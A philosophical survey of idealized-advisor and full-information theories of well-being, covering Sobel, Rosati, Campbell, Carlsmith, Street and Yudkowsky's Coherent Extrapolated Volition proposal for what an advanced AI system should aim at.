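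The advice model deals with all of these cases. An advisor can recommend looking up the film times, tasting the food or seeing a psychiatrist without wanting to do any of it herself. But Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, thinks that Smith gives up too much to get this result. The requirement was meant to connect a person's reasons with what can motivate him. Johnson argues that Smith's model either connects reasons only with advice, and so fails to meet that aim, or connects them with motivation, and so collapses into the example model.

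Johnson also thinks the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One could try to count the squash player's temper among the circumstances he has to cope with, though it is hard to imagine a fully rational man who is about to lose control of his temper.

The loss may be smaller than Johnson suggests. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to act only if he could reach the conclusion to do so by sound deliberation from the motivations he already has. Sobel objected that some reasons might be "superfragile", meaning that nobody can have them and be moved by them at the same time. Robertson replies that Williams required only that being moved is possible, not that it is possible while the person has the reason. Two things can each be possible without being possible together, as sitting and standing are. Her point seems to apply to the deluded man too. He cannot act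 on the thought that he is deluded while he is completely deluded, but the thought could move him in a clearer moment. That preserves some link between reasons and motivation, though a looser one than many subjectivists wanted.

The advice model also leaves out what the advisor should base her advice on. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares her to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. He wants this for his own sake, so his desire is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. If an advisor wants leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, she may just be unkind. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for her, which is what the theory is meant to explain. The advice's authority therefore has to come from the advisor's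 knowledge and from her being, in some sense, the same person as the one she advises.

### Telling the advisor the facts

The same facts can move a person differently depending on how she receives them, which complicates even the simplest way of informing an advisor, telling her the facts. Velleman raised this problem for Brandt, whose patient repeatedly brings the relevant information vividly to mind. Suppose Marta wants to know how dangerous the research ship is, and one crew member in a thousand dies on such a voyage. She could read the figure in a table, look at a photograph of the one who drowned, or watch a film of the other 999 coming home.

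None of these would mislead her about the odds, and she may have the figure in mind throughout, yet the photograph might put her off and the film might encourage her. Both are vivid, so asking for the most vivid presentation does not decide between them. Showing her everything would help only if there were a right amount of attention to give each, and the facts about the ship do not determine that amount.

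Velleman also doubted that there is a definite answer to what someone would want if he knew everything. Campbell (2006) quotes him in *Phenomenal Well-Being* as pointing out that nobody is capable of knowing everything, so it would require "significant alterations in his actual psychological makeup". Many different alterations might make it possible. A person with a vastly better memory and a person with a vastly quicker mind could both know everything and still want different things. A theorist could stipulate one of these alterations, but Campbell notes that the choice may be arbitrary, or made to get a result the theorist already likes.

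Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers how one person could come to know about many different lives. In the first model, the advisor receives accurate reports of these lives without living them. Sobel thinks this model fails because some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them.

This is controversial. Robertson recalls Harry Frankfurt suggesting to her that perhaps a person can see that raising a child is valuable only by raising one. She is sympathetic but believes that, strictly speaking, this is untrue. Sobel's objection does not depend on so strong a claim. A childless advisor might learn from reports that parenthood is worthwhile and still be unable to tell how it compares with a life of solitary research. The reports could include verdicts from people who have lived each life, but the advisor would still have to decide how much weight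 to give a contented researcher's verdict, which reflects what solitary researchers come to care about.

### Letting the advisor live the lives

If reports are not enough, the advisor might live all the lives herself. In Sobel's serial model, she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones, but her memories change the later lives. Campbell gives the example of an advisor whose lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her the first time, but after that she would expect it.

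The damage would be worse for the many lives that depend on what a person does not know. Someone who has never heard of any way of life but her own village's does not experience it as one option among many. An advisor who remembers forty other lives cannot experience that life in the same way. She can only act the villager's part or respond to what she knows and so live a different life. Loeb adds that the number of repetitions could affect her reactions, for example by making her bored or bitter.

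Sobel therefore considered an amnesia model, which he thought the most plausible. Before each life begins, the advisor forgets everything. She then lives that life as the actual person would, and gets all her memories back at the end. Campbell compares this to a series of dreams that each seem real while they last and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking.

Sobel's main objection is that remembering a life differs from living it. When the advisor's memories return, all the lives she has lived shape how she sees each one. If she was devout in one life and a convinced atheist in another, each will now look different from how it felt at the time. Sobel also worries that the process could drive her mad. A defender can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for that person would go mad, in which case no suitable advisor exists.

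If the advisor stays sane, she may have become so used to perfection that she thinks her actual self would be better off dead, as an ordinary person might think about living with severe brain damage. Sobel argues that she might be reacting to the contrast with her own condition, even though the actual life is perfectly good.

Sobel raises a further problem about which self to idealize. Campbell illustrates it with a woman, Susan, who could be idealized at five, at twenty or at her present age of fifty. If she would judge best at the end of her life, there are as many possible old Susans as ways her life could go from here. The idealized Susans may disagree, and picking one looks arbitrary.

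The objection that the advisor might go mad seems the weakest of these. Idealizers already give her a memory and powers of reasoning that no human being has, so they can also stipulate that she stays sane. The objection about returning memories is harder to avoid, because it does not depend on any weakness in her. She has to compare the lives from a single outlook, which will differ from the outlooks she had while living them.

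Campbell defends the amnesia model for a narrower purpose, which is to find out which of a person's possible lives would feel best from the inside. He calls this a question about satisfaction. Suppose Mary tries thirty-one flavours of ice cream in an hour and wants to rank the tastings. By the end she may have forgotten the fifth, and trying it again won't feel the same because her stomach is fuller. If she could relive each tasting exactly as it was, as often as she liked, she could compare them in pairs and rank them reliably. Anyone else who relived her tastings could do the same, because how satisfying each one was is part of the experience. Campbell thinks this is also true of whole lives. All the advisors should then agree, and it would not matter much which self was idealized or how.

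This reply works well for satisfaction because there is already a fact for the advisors to discover, which is how good each life felt. Railton's advisor has a different task, since her preference is what makes one life better for the person than another. Campbell recognizes this difference. He allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that her idealized self might not want it for her. He also says that the demand for a context of choice applies better to judgments that determine value than to judgments of satisfaction. For example, Marta could learn from a thousand relived days that the ship would feel slightly better and still want to be with her father.

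### Whether the advisor would speak for the person

Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the paper. The first concerns the advisor's authority. If a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her advisor must be able to empathize with them to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But the woman herself may have little empathy, so an empathetic advisor's wishes might not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate. It would be odd if he had to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him wanted him to.

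The woman could say that the advisor is not really her, but Rosati does not think this settles the matter. According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that a person can accept the advisor's authority as long as the fully informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led her to seek it. However, becoming fully informed might change an advisor so much that she acquires traits the actual person would find repugnant. Shemmer imagines an advisor who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and who wants her actual self to convert as well. It would be unreasonable for the actual self to follow, since she has not been told of any error in her present beliefs.

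Rosati's objection assumes that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about or could come to care about, a claim known as internalism about welfare. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, concludes that five arguments Rosati has given for this claim are all unsound. Campbell also doubts the claim. He imagines an addict who has to give up his addiction and will never appreciate the change. Campbell thinks it is not absurd to say that the addict is still better off, perhaps because he has regained his dignity.

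That example is persuasive, but an idealizer who uses it to answer Rosati gives up one of the main attractions of idealizing subjectivism, which was that nothing could be good for a person who is unmoved by it. Sarch himself argues instead that welfare must include something that does not depend on anyone's responses.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati while keeping the link to what people care about. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her current motivations. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to an advisor with more empathy.

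This seems right, so an advisor can differ from a person and still speak for her. But this does not help if she is proud of her bluntness, or if one of her ideals is kindness and another is complete honesty. Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial, and many of them surely would be. But the idealizer needs to say what makes a change of motivation beneficial, and cannot just point out that the advisor is pleased with it.

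Loeb pushes the worry about alienation further. He thinks a person's fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motivations could bear on that person's good, even when they are motivations for that person. Shemmer's example is a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. A sensible advisor would not tell the labourer to start on a difficult proof, but it is still puzzling why this mathematician's opinion should determine what is good for the labourer when another well-meaning mathematician's opinion would not.

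According to Loeb, full-information theories owe their appeal to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and no single theory can satisfy both. For example, as the advisor learns more, she becomes a better authority on the options, but she may also become less like the person whose motives made her opinion relevant.

Carlsmith asks what an ant or a rock would value if it were fully informed. The question about the rock has no good answer, because a rock has no attitudes for information to improve. Anyone trying to inform it would first have to give it a mind, and its values would then depend on which mind they chose. An ant does pursue some things and avoid others, but it could not understand the information without a larger mind, and there are countless ways to enlarge it. Depending on the method, the resulting creature might still care about its colony or might prefer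 chess.

Unlike a rock, a human being already has beliefs, memories and ideals that limit what would count as an improved version of her, so the question about her is not empty in the same way. If she needs only one more fact, such as the length of a voyage, it is usually clear what she would want once she knew it. But the more she is changed, the more her supposed values come from the person who designs the changes, and full information about every possible life would require very extensive changes.

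Rosati's second objection is that a fully informed advisor would have no standpoint from which to rank the lives. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because the chooser's tastes stay the same whichever she picks, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is partly choosing which sensibilities to have. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that, Rosati thinks, she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

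Norlin points out that this does not prove such an advisor is impossible, and that Rosati can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But he replies that nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, and people still compare them. If an advisor is obtuse whenever she is not living one of the lives, he expects that experiencing so many other viewpoints would gradually make her less obtuse.

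Campbell's first reply shows that the advisor can compare lives without occupying both standpoints at once. A novelist can enter fully into a cruel character and a kind one and still like the kind one better. But she does so because she keeps her own character throughout. The advisor can rank the lives if she keeps hers too, but the ranking will then depend on which traits she keeps. If she loses her obtuseness, as Campbell hopes, she will judge the obtuse life as someone who is no longer obtuse. That may be an excellent way to judge it, but an obtuse man could fairly ask why it counts as his own way of judging, and a full-information theorist cannot reply that sympathetic people are better at seeing which life is valuable.

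### Advisors who know less

Norlin suggests that these objections apply only to advisors who know everything about the options. If the advisor knows only as much as the person herself can know, he thinks Rosati might accept the theory. Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Such an advisor need not be a stranger. Marta's could be Marta herself in a month, after some rest and several conversations with people who have worked on the ship.

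The advisor may not need to know everything. Robertson considers a man who has reason to go to the library because he is ignorant about some subject. An advisor who shares his ignorance can still tell him to go, as long as she recognizes that he is ignorant.

Limiting the theory to what a person is "capable of knowing" creates a problem, as the example of smoking in 1920 shows. If the phrase covers whatever a smoker could have discovered with unlimited time and help, it includes the danger of lung cancer, but it starts to bring back the advisor Norlin wanted to do without. If it covers only what he could have learned from his doctor, the theory is wrong about whether he should smoke.

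Perhaps how much a person needs to know can depend on who she is and what she is choosing between. Fumagalli (2025) takes this view in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He calls theories that demand complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities "untenable", and defends theories that count the preferences a person can form from accurate information and considered judgment, even if those preferences are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. People treat informed consent to surgery this way, requiring a patient to understand the main risks but not to have studied medicine. The view is plausible for many practical purposes, but where two reasonable amounts of information would lead Marta to different choices, she will want to know which to go by.

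Murphy also thinks that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, but he prefers a simpler theory that counts people's actual desires instead of hypothetical ones. This removes the impossible advisor, but also the authority that anyone hoped to get by approximating her. A defender of actual desires then has to explain the smoker's mistake by appealing to the smoker's other desires, as Heathwood does with the cherry pie.

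Shemmer also arrives at a more modest advisor, but for different reasons. He considers four readings of Railton's proposal and thinks only one is coherent and gives definite answers. On this reading, an advisor may want a person to have a desire only if it would be rational for the person to adopt it on learning that the advisor wanted her to. If someone is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, the advisor can justify her advice because the person already wants to stay alive and could be shown evidence of what is in the glass. But Shemmer argues that an advisor who has tried vanilla ice cream and loves it cannot justify recommending it to a person who has eaten only chocolate, because nothing connects the advisor's experience with an aim that person has.

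Shemmer believes that this version of the theory avoids the argument that full information is incoherent, but he does not endorse it. It conflicts with the ordinary intuition that vanilla might be good for someone who has never tried it, so he concludes that we must abandon either such intuitions or the desire-based theory. This seems too strict if, as a follower of Hubin would say, that person already wants to enjoy what she eats. Shemmer refuses to appeal to this desire because he thinks a desire-based theory is partly meant to explain what pleasure is, and so cannot presuppose it. A subjectivist with another account of pleasure could let the advisor recommend vanilla. Even then, the advice would concern only means, so it would not help Marta choose between her father and the ship.

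One could also divide the work among several advisors. crazy88 and a co-author discuss this in connection with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They imagine a parliament of versions of a person, idealized from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, but none will have the experience to compare her own life with all the others. The two writers accept that this could defeat a theory of what makes a life good for someone, though perhaps not a method for finding out roughly what that person values.

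Finally, a defender can accept that some lives have no ranking. Campbell resists this in the case of satisfaction. Someone may say that an hour playing catch with his son and a good Thai meal are too different to compare. But if the meal is made worse, with a hair in the food, a rude waiter and too much spice, the game eventually becomes clearly more satisfying. Campbell concludes that both experiences were already on the same scale and that the original pair were too close to call, or "roughly equal".

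Rough equality is not transitive, as Campbell acknowledges. An advisor may find lives X and Y too close to call, and Y and Z too close to call, yet be certain that X is more satisfying than Z. Campbell has her compare every pair, giving a life two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one. This ranks X above Y although the advisor could not tell them apart, and only because Z was included, since X and Y alone would have tied. For satisfaction this may not matter, because the scores are only meant to help estimate an order that already exists. But if the advisor's preferences are what make one life better than another, there is no such order to estimate, and the method would let an irrelevant third life determine which of two lives is better for someone.

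It seems better to leave the gap. A theory of a person's good can be useful without ranking every pair of lives, just as an account of baldness can be useful without classifying every head. But some of the gaps will be in important places. If Rosati is right, they are most likely where a choice would change what sort of person someone becomes, and these are often the choices people most want advice on. Marta's advisor could still warn her against taking the post and resigning after a month. But if going to sea for the full two years and staying at home can't be ranked against each other, the advisor would have to leave that choice to Marta.

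## Which idealization procedure counts

A version of Marta who has rested for a month is more believable than one who fully understands every life open to her, but many other modestly idealized versions could also advise her. Marta could think for a month or a year, alone or with friends, in a calm mood or a passionate one. An idealizing subjectivist who wants one of the resulting versions to determine what is valuable for Marta has to say which one and why.

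Idealizers cannot say that the right procedure is the one that improves her thinking without changing her values. Carlsmith shows why with an imaginary robot called Clippy. Clippy's programmers have written its only goal, making as many paperclips as possible, into a particular slot in its design. They can give it more knowledge or a faster processor and then check that the goal is still in the slot. If the improved robot starts making staples, they know something has gone wrong. But they don't need the improved robot to find out what Clippy values, since they could have read the slot at the start.

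Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, though he allows that someone might dispute this. Marta has desires, principles, habits and beliefs, some of which conflict. The idealizer wants a procedure that turns these into something that can play the role of Clippy's written goal. Her values are then whatever the procedure returns, so nobody can check the procedure by comparing its result with her "real" values. Nobody can compare the result with values that hold independently of her either, because on this view there are none.

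Some procedures are obviously unacceptable, such as brainwashing Marta or operating on her until she wants only to eat bricks. To rule these out, the idealizer can appeal to facts about the world, to what Marta now thinks about ways of making up her mind, or to what she would think about them after idealization. Carlsmith finds problems with all three.

### Letting the facts decide

If the facts alone favoured some procedure, its authority would not depend on Marta's opinion of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, and Carlsmith suggests a reason for it beyond avoiding mistakes about means. If there are no independent values, the world can offer no further guidance to someone who already knows everything. She has no reason to put off a decision in case she learns something new, and she must decide for herself whatever the facts leave open.

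Carlsmith has some sympathy with this argument, but he wonders whether it applies to people who don't want the information. For example, a man might believe that his late brother was a war hero and want to burn the military records unread. If his ideal self has to read the records before deciding whether to burn them, the idealizer is holding him to a standard he rejects. If his ideal self doesn't have to read them, then not everyone's idealization requires full information.

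A bigger problem is that "the rest is up to her" leaves a great deal to settle. Many idealizers follow Hume in thinking that people cannot learn from facts what to want for its own sake. If so, it is hard to see why knowing all the facts would settle this when knowing some of them does not. Somebody who knows everything still has to decide what to do about her conflicting desires and intuitions.

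Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases and adjusts both until they fit together. Some idealizers hold that the end point of this process determines what is valuable. But the method has no rule for weighing a simple principle against a strong intuition.

Carlsmith's Cindy gave up average utilitarianism because it implied that adding miserable people to the world can be good. Total utilitarianism is just as simple, but it implies that 200 million people with a well-being of 1 are better than one million people with a well-being of 100, since the totals are 200 million and 100 million. If she finds this hard to believe, she can accept it anyway or add an exception to the principle. Suppose she gives the plain principle nine points out of ten for simplicity and five for fitting her intuitions,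 and gives the amended one four and eight. If the two considerations count equally, the plain principle averages 7 and the amended one 6. If intuitions count three times as much as simplicity, the plain principle averages 6 and the amended one 7. Cindy could know everything about both populations and her own brain without learning which weights to use.

One answer Carlsmith considers is to use whatever weights work in subjects with right answers, such as physics and mathematics. On this view, if simple theories are true more often in physics, Cindy should prefer them in ethics too. But the preference makes sense in physics because it helps people find the truth. The idealizer denies that there is an independent truth about value, so she needs some other reason to prefer simple theories in ethics.

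*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* answers the complaint that the method fails to determine which theory and principles to choose. It replies that critics assume one can choose without relying on judgment. This is a fair defence of the method as a way of reasoning, because scientists also have to use judgment. It is less useful to an idealizer who wants the end point to determine what is valuable. If the outcome depends on judgment, she has to say whose, and so has to look at the person as well as the facts.

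The same goes for other features that idealizers often add. They ask what a person would want in a cool hour, but the facts do not show that a cool hour is better than a heated one. They also remove biases, but a bias is normally a tendency to depart from the right answer, and here there is no right answer until the procedure has finished. Some imagine many copies of a person debating, voting and trading. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could pick the best voting rules for them without making value judgments.

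### Asking the person as she is

Perhaps Marta's own attitudes can settle these matters. She trusts decisions she makes slowly and talks over with her sister, and she distrusts those she makes in anger. The idealizer can then say that a slow procedure with plenty of conversation is right for her because she endorses it. This fits the spirit of subjectivism and answers the charge that a philosopher is imposing a favourite method on her.

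People are often as divided about how to decide as about what to do. Marta may also admire people who follow their strongest feelings without a long discussion. If so, she can't use an idealized self to resolve the conflict, because the conflict is about how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on the matter using the best rules.

Carlsmith thinks a defender would assume too much by replying that Marta already has a method, even if she could not describe it. On that view, she is uncertain in the same way as a pupil who knows how to do long division but has not yet finished the sum. Marta would do something in any fully described situation, but it doesn't follow that she would be carrying out a single plan. A teacher can tell that a pupil has slipped because the rules of long division exist apart from what the pupil writes down.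 If Marta decides one way on a sunny morning and the other way after a bad night, someone has to interpret one decision as her method and the other as a slip.

Another difficulty is that this approach lets some of Harriet's attitudes override others. She has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not have it. Most people think her wish should override the sadistic desire, but both are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about a desire should count for more. A man brought up to believe that music is sinful might wish he did not love it, yet it seems much better for him to keep the love of music and drop the wish. Presumably people side with Harriet's wish because they disapprove of cruelty, not because it is a desire about a desire.

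Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about consistency. If Marta values being consistent, this might be just one value to weigh against her others, but idealizers often treat it as a requirement that can eliminate other values completely. He thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency, but doesn't try to say it in his essay.

The approach also implies that Marta's opinion about procedures cannot be wrong. Suppose she trusts written lists of advantages and disadvantages, and her list favors going to sea and leaving her father. She may conclude that she should go, or she may lose confidence in the list because it gave so little weight to someone she loves. People often criticize their methods because of the results, and a theory that makes her present method the standard for everything else cannot explain this.

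Other people's methods can look mistaken too. Someone might sincerely endorse a procedure in which he never questions what his teachers told him before he was ten. If his own attitudes fix the procedure, the idealized self who determines what is valuable for him will know very little, but nearly all idealizers require that self to be well informed. An idealizer might reply that he would not want to use that procedure if he thought about it properly.

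### Asking the person as she would be

That thought appeals to his idealized attitudes, and on its own it is circular. What is valuable for him depends on the right idealization, which is the one he would choose if he were idealized. But we can't say what it means for him to be idealized without already knowing which idealization is right.

An idealizer can avoid the circularity by requiring only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that the person it produces would endorse it. This condition is well defined, and some procedures fail it. For example, if Marta went a month without sleep before deciding, she would probably wish she had decided some other way.

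Far too many procedures pass. Suppose an unscrupulous surgeon rewires Marta's brain so that she cares only about counting waves. She now thinks counting waves is the most important thing in the world, and she is grateful to the surgeon for helping her see it. Brainwashing can work the same way, since people who have undergone it may describe it as the moment they saw the light. In general, a procedure that gives someone a new value also gives her a reason to approve of it, because it led her to pursue what she now thinks worth pursuing.

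Self-ratification may even favour the wrong procedures. Successful indoctrination leaves people unable to see faults in how they were taught, so a fanatic is, if anything, more likely to pass the test than someone with a thoughtful education, who can often see its faults.

Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* discusses a related dilemma about Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and unbiased observer whose approval sets the standard for moral judgment. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord asked how anyone could test this standard. If the spectator judges his own patterns of approval, he is bound to approve of them, because Smith holds that approving of a response means finding that one shares it. If a second spectator judges the first, it is unclear why the second should not set the moral standard instead.

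Ben-Moshe's solution combines actual and idealized attitudes. The ideal spectator sets the standard for moral judgments, and actual people decide whether the spectator is fit to set it by asking whether they can recognize the best version of themselves in him. Ben-Moshe thinks most people can, because they already want to deserve approval as well as receive it, and because with some imagination and sympathy they could come close to seeing things as the spectator does. They could not come close to seeing things as an observer would who knew everything and felt everyone's feelings at once.

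This is a sensible reason to prefer a human ideal to a godlike one. It would rule out the wave-counter, whom the present Marta would not recognize as the best version of herself. But she might recognize both a devoted daughter and a dedicated scientist as her best self. Ben-Moshe is writing about morality, where he can rely on a general commitment to impartiality, even if people disagree about how far it extends. Marta's decision about her own life has no comparable shared starting point.

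### Ten copies and a thousand years

An idealizer might hope to avoid needing the person's approval by making the procedure so thorough that nobody could object to it. Carlsmith imagines one such proposal, in which what is valuable for someone is whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years.

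He asks why there are not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more layers of checking. Suppose each of the first ten copies of Marta reasons in a hundred steps, and ten more copies check each step. Checking those 1,000 steps takes 10,000 copies. If each checker also takes a hundred steps, and these are checked in the same way, the next layer contains ten million copies. However many layers there are, nobody checks the last one, which could contain a mistake that one more layer would have found. If there is no last layer, the first copies can never begin, because every copy is waiting for another's approval.

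In Carlsmith's case, there is no answer for the copies to approach apart from the one the procedure produces, so stopping after two layers instead of three may change what is valuable for Marta, unless further checks happen to make no difference. This differs from calculating pi by hand, where stopping earlier just means a larger error, because pi has a definite value wherever the person stops. The length of the procedure isn't the problem, since the procedure is hypothetical, and Carlsmith grants that a real person with limited time can reasonably defer to a process that is merely better than the alternatives.

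An idealizer could answer that if the two-layer procedure constitutes what is valuable for Marta, its last layer cannot be mistaken, so the worry makes no sense. That is true, but the surgeon could say the same about his operation. Someone who doubts the last layer is questioning whether this procedure, rather than a longer one, should settle what is valuable for her.

Ben-Moshe faces a similar regress, because his test for the spectator might need a further test. He offers three replies. First, the test only reassures people that they are using an appropriate standard. It does not determine which moral judgments are correct, so less depends on it. Second, he draws on Harry Frankfurt, who thought that a person does not need an endless series of desires about her desires, because when she identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Third, and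 Ben-Moshe thinks this may be the most important reply, standards beyond one's ideal self would be unintelligible to human beings, or would mean nothing to them.

This last reply gives a reason to stop before reaching something superhuman, but it doesn't explain why Marta should stop at ten copies, since she can understand what a hundred copies would be. Frankfurt's reply could stop the regress anywhere, but only because the person commits herself, and describing the procedure in more detail cannot show where she must do so.

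### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes an idealization procedure in much more detail than most philosophers do. He asked what a very powerful AI system should do if its programmers knew how to make it pursue a chosen aim. He answered that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

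Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" for the process that works out someone's volition from facts about his mind. Giving a process this name does not make it a good one. For example, someone could imagine replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpret the movements of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

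In a harder example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Examining his mind shows that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. This hope would grow stronger as he matured, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

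This is better than letting Fred's wishes about himself overrule his other wishes, because several different facts about Fred support the same conclusion. But the result depends on the extrapolation reducing his hatred. If it reduced his scruples instead, he might look back on his hesitation with contempt. The reason for reducing the hatred is that Fred now wishes he could be rid of it, so the procedure again relies on his present attitudes.

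Yudkowsky also proposes three measures of how far to trust the result, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace:

- Spread is the extent to which a volition is unpredictable or random. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, his volition about the banana has spread.
- Muddle is the extent to which it is inconsistent. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't.
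- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to him now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

Distance and spread should weaken an instruction to act much more than a warning against acting. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the results are too chaotic, the system should leave the problem alone and call a programmer.

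These are sensible precautions, but they cannot identify the right dynamic. If the surgeon's operation always produces a perfectly consistent wave-counter, it has no spread and no muddle. Only distance counts against it, because the present Marta would find it hard to see why she should spend her life counting waves. Excluding bad procedures therefore depends mostly on distance, which measures how a result looks to the person as she is now.

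The proposal's rule for choosing the dynamic is that people's volitions should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky saw that this could be circular, since a person can't usefully ask what definition of wisdom she would choose if she were wiser. She can instead ask what definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, and then use the answer to ask again, until perhaps the answers stop changing. So the programmers have to choose the first dynamic themselves. It only needs to be good enough to work out which dynamic people would prefer, and it can then replace itself with that one.

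This avoids the circle by starting from something definite. It does not guarantee a unique result, because different starting points might lead to different dynamics, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this as long as people end up with a good place to live. That seems reasonable for someone designing a machine, but it would not satisfy a philosopher who wants the final dynamic to determine what counts as a good place to live. Yudkowsky also says the system would have no moral authority over anybody who disagreed with it.

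*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in the online reference work Arbital, recommends the proposal only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI system with a complicated aim. One reason is that even terms such as "know more" seem to involve value judgments. If extrapolated volitions don't agree about something, the system should leave it alone. If they agree about nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating and should think again. But the entry warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one the programmers finally accepted would probably be the first whose remaining flaws they couldn't see. It makes sense to call a definition silly or flawed only if the programmers can already judge, to some extent, what it would be to help someone.

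Arbital illustrates the point about helping with someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on her pizza. A helper could let her choose among all three at once, work out which she would enjoy most, or leave the toppings to her and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also ask what she would request after learning that her preferences are circular. All of these are more helpful than refusing to serve her, but they could lead to different pizzas, and the example does not show that any one of them is the pizza she really values.

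A detail of the procedure can matter a great deal. Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which different parties bargain over decisions, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. The entry credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a serious problem. Suppose 1 per cent of the participants want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is a hundred times as bad as the heaven the others want is good. Without an agreement, the others have a 99 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −100, for an expected value of −0.01. They would do better to let the minority use all the resources for something harmless. A rule that seems fair because it gives everyone an equal chance could therefore give the worst participants control of the whole future. An idealizer who replaces the crowd with competing parts of a single person would also have to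 choose such rules.

### Mistakes by one's own standards

Sharon Street, a constructivist about reasons, offers a way to define mistakes without an elaborate hypothetical self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that constructivists of this general kind think there are truths about what people ought to do, but that these truths depend on agents' practical standpoints. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's definition from 2008. On her view, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgments about reasons, and its being a reason consists in this.

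Suppose Marta judges that she has conclusive reason to be with her father tonight. She knows that she can get there only by train, but says that she has no reason at all to take the train. She is making a mistake, and we can show this without appealing to an outside standard. Street thinks that judgments about reasons are logically connected in this way, and that someone who completely ignored these connections would not be making judgments about reasons.

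This deals with some of the problems with present attitudes. Any of Marta's judgments can be mistaken, because her other judgments can count against it. She can criticize her favourite method of deciding because it would have her neglect her father, or criticize her feelings about her father because they came from a method she distrusts. Judgments about judgments don't automatically take priority. The wave-counter's approval of the surgeon is also irrelevant to what Marta has reason to do today, since that depends on her present standpoint.

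The test works less well when a set of judgments conflicts as a whole. Carlsmith's Giovanni, for example, has three beliefs about expensive suits and children in danger, and any two of them imply that the third is false. If he examines each from the standpoint of the other two, all three fail, even though he could consistently keep any two. He needs a way to decide which to give up. Carlsmith stipulates that if Giovanni had to drop one, it would be the belief that the drowning child's case and the distant child's are morally alike. Street could count this disposition as part of Giovanni's standpoint if he judges that belief to be the least secure. But if he has no such judgment and merely happens to drop it when pressed, it is unclear why this should show which belief was wrong.

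How much scrutiny a judgment has to withstand also matters. If scrutiny means working out what follows logically from Marta's present judgments, the standard is definite however long she spends on it. But often it will not settle which option she should choose. She judges that her father's frailty is a reason to stay and that the research is a reason to go. These judgments are consistent, so both can pass. If scrutiny means reflecting until she forms a new judgment about which reason is stronger, Street's test would need an account of the right kind of reflection, and the difficulties about procedures would return.

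### Small steps

One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay suggested that a person could take "little baby steps" in which each self approves the next, instead of choosing any procedure that would ratify itself. Marta might approve of a version of herself who has slept properly, that version might approve of one who has talked to the ship's crew, and so on. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to have in mind and defer to.

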